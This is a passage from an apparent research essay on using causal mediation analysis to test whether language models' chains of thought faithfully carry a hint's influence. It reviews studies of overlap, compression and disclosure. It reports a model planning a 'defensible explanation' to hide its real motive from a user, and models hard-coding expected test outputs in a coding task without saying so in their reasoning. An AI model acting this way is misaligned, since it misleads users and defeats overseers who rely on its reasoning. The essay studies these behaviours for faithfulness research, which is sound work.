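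D'Amour and colleagues give a related limit using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the average evidence about which prompt produced a text. A chain's divergence is the sum of each token's contribution, given the tokens before it. With η = 0.1 and equally common prompts, strict overlap limits this sum to 1.76. Changing the probability of a choice from 50% to 55% adds 0.005, so 300 such tokens add 1.5, which is under the limit, and 1,000 add 5, which is over it. Many tokens in a real chain are almost certain under either prompt and add nearly nothing, so the sum depends mainly on the tokens where the model had a real choice.

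A chain still differs from an activation over the prompt because the model samples the chain, so the same question can produce many chains, some of which may occur under both prompts. Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*, distinguish structural violations of positivity, where a combination cannot occur, from random ones, where it happens to be missing from the sample. Extrapolating from a regression may be reasonable for a random violation, but no statistical procedure can repair a structural one. Activations over a fixed prompt cause structural violations, while long chains usually cause random ones, although 10,000 runs may be far too few to produce the missing combinations.

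### When only one of the mixed cells is usable

Estimating the mixed cell θ(1,0) requires hinted runs to cover the mediator values that occur without the hint, while estimating the other mixed cell, θ(0,1), requires the reverse, that unhinted runs cover the values that occur with the hint.

Suppose half the hinted chains mention the professor, no unhinted chain does, and the chains are otherwise alike. For θ(1,0), the researcher gives the hinted chains that mention the professor a weight of 0 and the other hinted chains a weight of 2. This halves the effective sample size but causes no other harm. For θ(0,1), half the hinted chains have no counterpart among the unhinted runs, so the researcher cannot estimate the pure indirect effect. The natural direct and indirect effects can still be estimated.

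Chatton and colleagues developed a method to check this when the mediator has a few categories. It uses decision trees to find subgroups in which a mediator value is very rare under one treatment, then checks whether the value is common enough in the same subgroup under the other treatment to matter. They applied it to 6,224 university students to study whether religious involvement mediates the effect of childhood exposure to violence on violence towards a partner. All the violations affected the cell combining exposure with the religious involvement of unexposed students. The opposite cell had none, so they used the decomposition based on it. The exposed group had only 1,175 students, which probably explains many of the violations.

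This check would suit a coded claim or a confidence rating. For continuous mediators, Chatton and colleagues expect positivity to fail in general and suggest dividing the values into categories, which is practical for a single number but not for 4,096 activation values.

### An application to toxic text

A non-exhaustive search found no study that applies a cross-fitted, multiply robust score to chains of thought or activations. The closest application found uses weighting alone. In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) estimated how much of a prompt's effect on toxic output passes through each MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. They were concerned that MLPs that only respond to a conversation's topic could look responsible for toxicity.

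They gave prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts collection to two small models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini. GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of Bloomz's responses and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. An algorithm sorted the prompts into three topics. For each toxic response, they estimated how toxicity would change if an MLP's activations had come from another prompt while the prompt stayed the same. This is a pure indirect effect, although they call it the natural indirect effect.

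Simple models of the densities gave extreme weights, so Fotouhi and colleagues used *entropy balancing*, which looks for weights that are as equal as possible while removing the association between the prompt and the other variables. The method works with products of the prompt's coordinates and the mediator's. For Bloomz, 768 prompt coordinates and 1,536 activation coordinates would give about 1.2 million products, so they reduced the prompt and the activations to 25 principal components each, which gives 625 products.

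They warn that positivity may still fail because the prompt determines the activations. Reducing the number of dimensions makes it more likely, but not certain, that other prompts could have produced similar activations. They also limited extreme values by setting terms in their average below the 5th percentile or above the 95th to the values at those percentiles. This stabilises an estimate, but it can remove most of what belongs in the average. For example, if 97 terms equal 0.1 and three equal 30, it lowers the average from about 1 to 0.1.

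With topic taken into account, the effects were spread more evenly across MLPs, especially in Bloomz. Fotouhi and colleagues conclude that toxicity is less localised than it appears without the adjustment. The result is preliminary. Toxicity differed little between topics, ranging from 6.6% to 8.7% in Bloomz and from 4.8% to 5.9% in Phi-3-mini, so topic in this form could explain only a limited amount. The change in the weights might account for some of the flattening. The researchers left it to later work to test the conclusion directly by switching off the MLPs and measuring toxicity again.

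### Compressing the mediator

Keeping 25 principal components also changes which effect is measured. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, keeping any 25 raises the effective sample size to about 7,800. But if every coordinate influences the answer equally, those 25 carry only 0.6% of the activation's indirect effect, and the other 99.4% counts as direct. Keeping 400 coordinates retains 10% of the indirect effect but leaves an effective sample size of about 180.

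If the dropped part is related to the kept part, it also becomes an intermediate confounder. Suppose the hint raises a kept feature and a dropped feature by one unit each. A unit of the kept feature adds 0.1 to the probability of the hinted answer, and a unit of the dropped one adds 0.3. If the two features vary independently within each prompt version, the estimated indirect effect is 0.1, which is correct for the kept feature. If the dropped feature instead rises by 0.5 on average when the kept one rises by 1, the estimate is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25. This is too high for the kept feature alone and too low for both features together, whose combined effect is 0.4.

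Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, show that good overlap can be misleading after compression. They asked models whether a photo contained, for example, a male or a female nurse, and studied how the gender word affected the probability of "yes". For their statistical estimates, they reduced each layer's activation to one principal component. They report perfect overlap and a natural indirect effect near zero, yet changing the full activation shifted the output.

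Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models can represent gender without using it in ordinary runs. A simpler explanation is that the single component left out the information that mattered, since the intervention changed the whole activation. The near-zero figure also needs checking because the natural indirect effects in the paper's main tables are mostly nonzero and almost equal to the effects of the intervention. In another test, the share of the effect attributed to one layer ranged from 58% to 96%, depending on how they summarised the activation.

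Replacing the question W with a short embedding causes a similar problem. Cao (2026), in *When Reconstruction Is Not Enough*, studied simulated medical records compressed by a neural network. The network learned to reproduce the records but dropped a code that appeared in only 10% of them and affected the treatment, the mediator and the outcome. In one setting, the 95% intervals for the indirect effect contained the true value 37.5% of the time with 1,000 records and 1.5% with 3,000. The bias stayed at about 0.18, so the larger sample only narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

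Cross-fitting barely changed this bias, which was 0.184 with it and 0.183 without it. The total effect was nearly correct, but the direct effect was too low by about as much as the indirect effect was too high. Cao also proves that no training objective based only on the background variables can guarantee that the compressed version keeps what the causal analysis needs, no matter how well the network reproduces those variables. Adding the missing code back by hand restored coverage to 96.5%.

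### Keeping only what predicts the answer

Some coordinates that reveal the prompt may not influence the answer. If the researcher could find and remove them, overlap would improve without any loss. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) uses this idea to estimate the effect of a property of a text, such as whether an email is polite. The email's words show whether it is polite, so adjusting for the whole text leaves no overlap.

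Their method works in three steps.

1. Train a language model to predict the outcome from the text, with separate predictions for polite and rude emails.
2. Keep only these two predictions for each email and estimate the probability of politeness from them.
3. Put the predictions and the probability into a cross-fitted score.

This works if neither prediction depends on the parts of the text that reveal politeness but don't otherwise affect the outcome. The method then estimates a form of controlled direct effect, the effect of politeness with the other relevant parts of the text held fixed.

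Gui and Veitch tested their estimator on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products with simulated outcomes. Its 95% intervals were too narrow, containing the true effect in 57% to 87% of the tests, depending on the setting. This was still a large improvement over intervals based on the outcome predictions alone, which contained it in at most 2%. The average error also fell in most settings, in one case from 0.563 to 0.088.

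For a hint experiment, the corresponding step would be to replace the activation with one number, μ(1,M,W), the predicted answer under the hinted prompt. This number contains everything about the activation that θ(1,0) requires, so overlap in it would be enough. But the researcher has to know μ at unhinted activations, where the hinted runs provide no information. A direction that stays constant in all the hinted runs will look irrelevant, even if moving it to its unhinted value would change the answer. Discarding that direction moves its influence into the direct effect.

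Feature selection is more promising when redundant features cause the separation. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, simulated a treatment that depended on one hidden variable with good overlap, but recorded that variable through many sparse features. As the number of features grew, more of the estimated treatment probabilities fell below 0.03 or above 0.97. Removing redundant features could restore overlap in that case, but it cannot when the direction that reveals the hint also carries its influence.

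### Trimming and small shifts

Another option is trimming, which drops runs whose estimated probabilities are too close to 0 or 1. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the share of runs with probabilities between η and 1 − η is at most the best classifier's error rate divided by η. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, that error rate is about 0.07%, so keeping only runs with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 would leave at most 0.7% of them. The actual share is about 0.2%, or 40 of 20,000 runs. With 400 coordinates, about half would remain.

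In those 40 runs, the activation would give almost no sign of whether the hint was present, so they would provide little evidence about how the hint usually works. Trimming also selects runs by their mediators, which the hint affects. If a researcher does trim, it is better to drop whole questions, including both prompt versions, and to describe the questions that remain.

The researcher can instead estimate the effect of moving the hinted mediators only slightly towards the unhinted ones. Hejazi, van der Laan and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Causal Mediation Analysis for Stochastic Interventional (In)direct Effects*, discuss *stochastic interventions*, which change the distribution of a variable without fixing its value. One version, exponential tilting, makes some values more common and others less common without introducing new ones. They apply it to the treatment, but it also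 works for the mediator. Each hinted run gets a weight equal to its density ratio raised to a power t, rescaled so that the weights average 1 for each question. At t = 0 the hinted distribution is unchanged, and at t = 1 it becomes the unhinted one if there is enough overlap.

In the example with independent coordinates, this moves the centre of the hinted activations a fraction t of the way to the unhinted centre, and the mean squared weight is exp(0.01dt²). With d = 4,096 coordinates and 10,000 hinted runs, the effective sample size is about 6,600 for t = 0.1 and 250 for t = 0.3. The data are therefore sufficient to estimate the effect of a small shift, though not of a full replacement.

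But the result is the effect of that shift, not the natural indirect effect. If moving a tenth of the way lowers the probability of the hinted answer by 0.02, the full move would lower it by 0.20 only if the response were linear. Tilting also has no effect on an activation computed over a fixed prompt, because each question has only one hinted value to reweight. It is more useful for sampled chains and activations computed over them.

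Someone who can run the model can make a small shift directly by blending the activations from the two prompts. In their main tests, Zhao and colleagues moved the activation 40% of the way towards its value under the other prompt. The effect grew steadily with the size of the move in deep language layers but hardly changed in early layers.

### Bounds and real interventions

If no hinted run resembles the unhinted ones, the data are consistent with any θ(1,0) between 0 and 1. With θ(0,0) = 0.10, the natural direct effect could be anything from −0.10 to 0.90. Partial overlap narrows the range. Suppose 30% of unhinted runs have close counterparts among the hinted runs, and those counterparts give the hinted answer with an average probability of 0.40. Then θ(1,0) is at least 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12 and at most 0.12 + 0.70 = 0.82. This range accounts only for the missing comparisons, so hidden confounding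 could widen it further.

A range this wide is a good reason to intervene on the model if possible. Patching an unhinted activation into a hinted run produces the missing observation, so the researcher doesn't need a density ratio. If patching every run takes too much compute, a random sample of patches can correct a surrogate's predictions, as with swapped chains.

As with a swapped chain that doesn't fit its prompt, the result may still be a poor guide to ordinary runs.

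### Checking for overlap

A researcher should run these checks before looking at the estimated effects.

| Check | Warning sign | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy on held-out questions | Close to 100% | The classifier may be too weak to find the difference |
| Average density ratio over hinted runs | Far from 1 | Individual ratios may still be wrong |
| Share of the total weight held by the largest 1% of weights | Most of the total | The weights may be even but wrong |
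| Effective sample size | A small fraction of the hinted runs | As above |
| Estimates with different numbers of components | Large changes | Every version may omit the same direction |

High accuracy in predicting the prompt from the mediator is the clearest evidence of poor overlap. Strict overlap means that every mediator has a probability of at least η of coming from each prompt, and D'Amour and colleagues prove that no classifier can then be right more than 1 − η of the time. If held-out accuracy is 97%, then η is at most about 0.03, apart from sampling error, so some mediators have a chance of about 3% or less of coming from one of the prompts. The classifier should take the question as input along with the mediator, because overlap has to hold for each question.

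The weights need more than one check because a poor classifier can make them seem reliable. Suppose the software limits probabilities to between 0.05 and 0.95, and every hinted run reaches the upper limit. The hinted runs then all have the same ratio, 0.053, so the effective sample size equals the full number of runs. But the average ratio is also 0.053, when it should be 1. The researcher should check this average before rescaling the weights to average 1, because rescaling would hide the problem.

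Changing the number of components is useful, but the results can be hard to interpret. In Cao's simulations with 3,000 records, the estimates varied across compressed versions by 0.112 on average when compression had lost an important confounder, and by 0.110 when there was no such confounder to lose. In the second case, the variation came from versions with too few dimensions. The amount of variation therefore did not show whether the preferred version was adequate.

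Another of Cao's checks, which worked better, adds the original variables back to each fitted model and tests whether its predictions improve on held-out data. With 3,000 records, it flagged the inadequate version every time and never flagged the adequate one. With a weaker confounder, it flagged the problem 99% of the time with 3,000 records but only 28% with 1,000. A researcher could adapt the check to activations by testing whether the full activation predicts the answer better than its components do. This can reveal a dropped direction only if the direction varies among recorded runs of the same prompt.

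Suppose the estimated indirect effect is 0.05 with 25 components and 0.30 with 400, while the effective sample size falls from 7,800 to 180. The larger estimate may include influence that the smaller mediator left out, or it may come from a few heavily weighted runs. Patching the same 25 and 400 components in a few hundred runs would help distinguish these explanations. If only recorded runs are available, the researcher should report both estimates and say which components each treats as the mediator.

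## What a pair of estimates says about faithfulness

If researchers swap whole chains that the model wrote itself, on every question, and estimate both effects precisely, they learn how much of the hint's influence on the answer depends on the chain's text. That is only part of faithfulness. A chain can influence the answer by some means other than its argument. Even when the argument does change the answer, the chain may not show where that argument came from.

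### Five patterns

A large indirect effect with a small direct effect means that, with the professor's remark in the prompt, the model mostly goes back to answering Mississippian when it is given a chain written without the remark. This rules out a model that would answer Hohokam whatever the chain contained, but the model may still settle on Hohokam first and then depend on the chain it writes in support. It may also be copying a conclusion from the end of the chain. If θ(0,1) is close to θ(0,0), the chain has little effect unless the remark is also in the prompt.

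In the reverse pattern, the hint changes the answer even when the chain stays the same. The model may still be using its chain. The hint may have changed the chain very little, and swapping two nearly identical chains has almost no effect, however much a very different chain would change the answer. Or the model may use the chain to check a tentative answer. If the hint changes the result of that check on only 5% of questions, the average indirect effect will be small, even though the chain decides the answer on those questions.

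When the direct and indirect effects are both large, say 0.35 each, the hint may act through both paths on every question. Or it may have a direct effect of 0.70 on half the questions and an indirect effect of 0.70 on the other half. Only estimates for individual questions can distinguish these cases, and the difference matters to a reader who wants to know when to trust a chain of thought.

The effects can also have opposite signs. If the direct effect is positive and the indirect effect negative, the reader may see an argument for Mississippian followed by the answer Hohokam. This is one possible reading of what Zaman and Srivastava found for Qwen-3-32B. If the signs are reversed, the remark directly makes the answer Hohokam less likely, but makes it more likely through its influence on the model's written argument. The argument then matches the answer, so the reader has no reason to be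 suspicious.

The total effect can be near zero even when the hint influences the model. If the direct effect is 0.30 and the indirect effect is −0.30, the reasoning cancels the hint's direct effect, and a model with no room to reason might follow the hint. The hint may also shift answers to different questions in opposite directions, so the effects cancel on average. If both effects are near zero on every question, the hint was too weak for the test to show how the model uses its stated reasoning.

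### Influence without meaning

A large indirect effect does not establish faithfulness, mainly because a chain contains more than reasons. It usually also states an answer, and it has a style and a length.

The answer stated at the end of a reasoning chain can strongly affect the model's own answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models correct reasoning that ended with a wrong answer. Accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero in models of about 7 billion parameters from five families, although the effect was much weaker in larger models. Yet when these models wrote their own chains, they appeared to settle on an answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. A model may therefore work towards an answer step by step when it writes a chain, but copy the last line when it reads a finished one. Swapping whole chains measures how the model reads them, so copying could account for much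 of the indirect effect.

In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) masked different parts of the reasoning chains that GPT-OSS-120B had written for competition mathematics problems, then made the model answer immediately.

| Parts hidden from the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.3% |
| All letters in the chain | 96.0% |
| The correct answer, wherever the chain states it | 73.3% |
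| Letters and the correct answer | 68.1% |
| The question and the correct answer | 63.7% |
| The question, letters and the correct answer | 18.8% |
| All digits in the chain, including the answer | 0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the prose is redundant and the numbers are essential, but the last rows of the table suggest a narrower conclusion. With the question and the stated answer hidden, masking the letters lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 18.8%, so the prose carries information that the model can use when it has no other source. Shuffling the lines of the chain hardly changed accuracy, which suggests the model did not need to follow the argument in order. These are numerical problems, though, so the results may not apply to a chain about the Hohokam, which consists almost entirely of words.

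They also inserted a false answer up to three times as often as the true one, and accuracy did not fall. This seems to conflict with Garcia's result, but the model was much larger and the true answer was still in the chain.

The length of a chain is less likely to carry the hint's effect. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) compared pairs of chains in which the same model followed the same plan on the same question, but one chain was at least 1.5 times as long. For 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer chains were 0.5 percentage points less accurate on a set of mathematics problems. For some models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the longer chains were 1.9 points more accurate, and the extra text in the successful ones more often checked the work. In a separate test with the numbers hidden, fuller wording helped, but filler of the same length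 did not. Wang and Reid measured accuracy rather than the effect of a hint, so a researcher should still compare the lengths of hinted and unhinted chains.

Researchers can narrow down what carries the effect by repeating the swap with less and less of the original text. In the invented example below, the hint stays in the prompt, and the researcher makes the same changes to both chains.

| What remains of the chains | Hinted answer after the unhinted chain | Hinted answer after the hinted chain | Indirect effect |
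|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Everything except the conclusion | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| The same text, paraphrased | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Only the factual claims, in neutral wording and random order | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.20 |

Removing the conclusions lowers the effect by 0.25, so nearly half of it depended on them. The remaining 0.20 is good evidence that the claims themselves affect the answer. The size of each drop depends on the order of the changes, because one part of a text can make up for the loss of another. The researcher should also test the conclusion without the argument. If the conclusion alone raises the probability to 0.85, the argument adds nothing once the conclusion is present.

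The line between a claim and a conclusion is not always clear. If the question asks which culture was once called the temple-mound builders, a chain that gives the Hohokam that name has practically stated the answer. Style and meaning also overlap. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that paraphrasing chains removed their expressions of doubt and made reasoning less accurate, apparently because models corrected themselves less often. "Wait, that may be wrong" is a matter of style, but it also marks a claim that needs checking. An effect that disappears after paraphrasing may therefore have depended on wording that a careful reader would count as part of the reasoning.

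*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) sets a stricter standard for treating the written text as the place where the model reasons. Changing a relevant step should change the answer, and extra computation without the same content should not have the same effect. The model's commitment to an answer should also follow the text rather than form earlier in the activations. Swapping chains tests only the influence of the text, so testing the other two conditions requires a filler control and readouts from the activations.

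### Large direct effects on easy questions

A model that can answer from the prompt alone has little need for its chain. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* altered one step of a chain that had led to a correct answer, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B carried the error through to a wrong answer more often on benchmarks where its normal accuracy was lower: in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (86.5% accuracy), 22.3% on MMLU (74.8%) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (57.9%).

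The edits to GSM8K changed numbers or operations, while the others mostly changed claims in words, so the study also tried each kind of edit on the other kind of task. Edits in words led to errors in 6.5% of cases on GSM8K, and numerical edits led to errors in 64.5% of cases on multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. Task difficulty therefore seems to matter much more than the kind of edit. Part of the difference could be because almost any disruption causes more mistakes on a task the model finds hard. But the wrong continuations also reused more of the inserted text than those that ignored the error, which suggests the model was following that text.

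When a model answers an easy question without relying on its chain of thought, a hint in the prompt can also affect the answer without going through the chain. The chain may still be a correct solution that the model did not need, like written working for 12 + 7. A large direct effect shows that the chain is a poor guide to the hint's influence, but it is not evidence that the model intended to mislead. Reporting the effects separately for easy and hard questions, with difficulty measured in runs without the hint, would show whether the direct effect occurs only on questions that need no reasoning.

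### Influence and disclosure

Whether a chain mentions an influence does not determine whether that influence affects the answer through the chain. The table shows the four combinations for a switch to Hohokam.

| | The chain credits the professor | The chain doesn't mention the professor |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly indirect effect** | The chain defers to the professor, and the model relies on that argument | The chain makes a false claim about temple mounds, and the model relies on it |
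| **Mostly direct effect** | The chain defers to the professor, but the model would answer Hohokam with a different chain | The chain makes the same false claim, but the claim has no effect |

The chain in the lower left is honest about the professor, although a mediation test would find that the hint bypassed it.

Zaman and Srivastava found traces of unmentioned hints by decoding intermediate activations into their highest-scoring words. Words such as "Stanford" and "professor" appeared among the top five at some points in reasoning chains that never used them, often near the word "answer" or at the start of a numbered step. This suggests that the hint was still active while the model reasoned, but it does not show that these activations changed the answer.

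Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested influence and disclosure separately. They wrote 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, for which models almost always included one particular item. They then inserted text into the model's reasoning stating a decision to leave that item out. The text gave either an absurd reason, such as avoiding Einstein out of hatred for humans, or a plausible one, such as the misuse of Einstein's name by pseudoscientific groups. Three models answered each request 100 times without an insertion and 100 times with each kind of reason, for 45,000 generations in total. Afterwards, the researchers asked the models why the item was missing.

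| Model | Included the item: no insertion | Included the item: absurd reason | Included the item: plausible reason | Admitted the absurd reason | Admitted the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted text changed the answers, lowering inclusion by 56 to 93 percentage points. Because the researchers inserted it, this is the effect of an edit, not the natural indirect effect of a prompt. The text also stated both a decision and a reason for it. Qwen3-235B followed the absurd and plausible versions about equally often, so the decision may have mattered far more than the reason.

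On average, the models cited the absurd reason in 8% of cases and the plausible one in 40%. They often gave unrelated explanations instead, such as representing more fields of science. DeepSeek-R1's rate for the plausible reason may be too low, because Hao and colleagues describe asking the follow-up question after every insertion, even when the item had stayed in the list. If the model cited that reason only for lists that left the item out, the rate among those lists would be about 63%. The same correction raises its rate for the absurd reason only to about 7%.

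The printed conversations also contain an instruction that the reasoning is private and that the user cannot see it without permission. A model might take this as a reason not to repeat its reasoning. In one conversation, DeepSeek-R1 recalls the real motive and plans a "rational, defensible explanation" to hide it, so forgetting does not explain that case. Hao and colleagues also found that activations during false explanations aligned with a direction associated with flattery, but their headline correlation of 0.56 is the highest for any item and may not be typical.

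In this experiment, a monitor could have read the reason in the chain, but the later explanation to the user failed to disclose it. Anyone testing disclosure therefore has to specify whether they are testing the chain or the explanation.

### Measures that need no hint

The NDE and NIE concern an influence that the researcher has chosen to test. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose three properties that researchers can measure without adding a hint:

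- *Sufficiency*: the chain leaves little uncertainty about the answer. The measure is H(Y | M), the entropy of the answer according to a separate model that reads the chain.
- *Completeness*: once the chain is known, the prompt gives little further information about the answer.
- *Necessity*: changing the chain changes the answer.

For completeness and necessity, they prefer measures based on gradients, which describe how sensitive the model's answer is to a tiny change at each token. They add up this sensitivity separately over the prompt, the chain and the answer. A small share for the prompt suggests that the chain is complete, and a large share for the chain suggests that it is necessary.

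Jia and colleagues checked the measures on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of its chains and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, so they expected Qwen3-8B to rank as more faithful. The entropy and gradient measures ranked it that way. Another measure of necessity, which blocked the answer's access to the chain and recorded how far the answer probabilities moved, ranked the models in the opposite order. These results give the entropy and gradient measures only limited support, because an unrelated measure has an even chance of ranking two models correctly. The check also judged faithfulness by whether the chain disclosed the hint, which may not match whether the chain mediated the answer.

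These measures could reveal reliance on a shortcut that nobody thought to test, and sufficiency also indicates whether an outside reader could work out the answer from the chain. The NDE and NIE do neither. But the new measures don't isolate a particular cause. If a chain concludes "Hohokam", the model still has to use the prompt to find that this is option B. That ordinary use of the question raises the prompt's share of the gradient. It largely cancels out of the NDE, because the options are the same with and without the hint. Gradients also describe the effects of tiny changes, so a chain share of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of a hint's effect passes through the chain.

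Jia and colleagues then modified reinforcement learning. In their most consistent method, only the chain's tokens contribute directly to the parameter update. They tested it on arithmetic problems with a hint that was correct 75% of the time. After standard training, changing the hint's value in the prompt moved the answer more than changing it in the chain. After the new training, the two changes had similar effects or the change in the chain had the larger one. This is good evidence that the new training shifted influence to the chain, although they did not estimate the natural effects.

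The training often made shortcuts more visible without removing them. In a programming task, models passed nearly all the tests they could see but only about 32% of hidden tests, because they learned to store the expected outputs in a table. The chain of thought almost never revealed this after standard training, but usually did after the new training. In another test, Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics without hints and was then given wrong hints. It followed them about as often after either kind of training, but with the new method, about 90% of the chains in which it followed a hint showed implicit signs of doing so.

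That 90% is hard to interpret because, in the arithmetic task, an implicit mention meant only that the chain contained the hinted number. If the same rule applied here, any chain that followed a wrong hint and stated its final answer would count as an implicit mention. Explicit acknowledgements are better evidence. They held steady with the new method but declined with standard training.

### A checklist for published claims

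1. **Which effect does the study report?** Look for the formula and all four cells.
2. **What is the mediator?** For a claim about stated reasoning, it should be the complete raw chain, written by the model under test.
3. **Which questions count?** A result from switched answers or silent chains may not apply to the rest.
4. **Where does the chain state its answer?** Garcia recommends describing the format, testing the question without a chain and, in studies that corrupt steps, trying every position.
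5. **Does the model have to answer immediately?** Without a chain, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 46% of the competition problems in Chen and colleagues' study when it could write freely and none when it had to answer at once. New reasoning after a swap can hide the effect of the supplied chain.
6. **Do the controls match the claim?** A claim about meaning needs results without the conclusion and after paraphrasing. A claim about honesty needs a separate measure of disclosure.
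7. **If the estimate comes from recorded runs, is there enough overlap?** Look for the effective sample size and a comparison with some real swaps.
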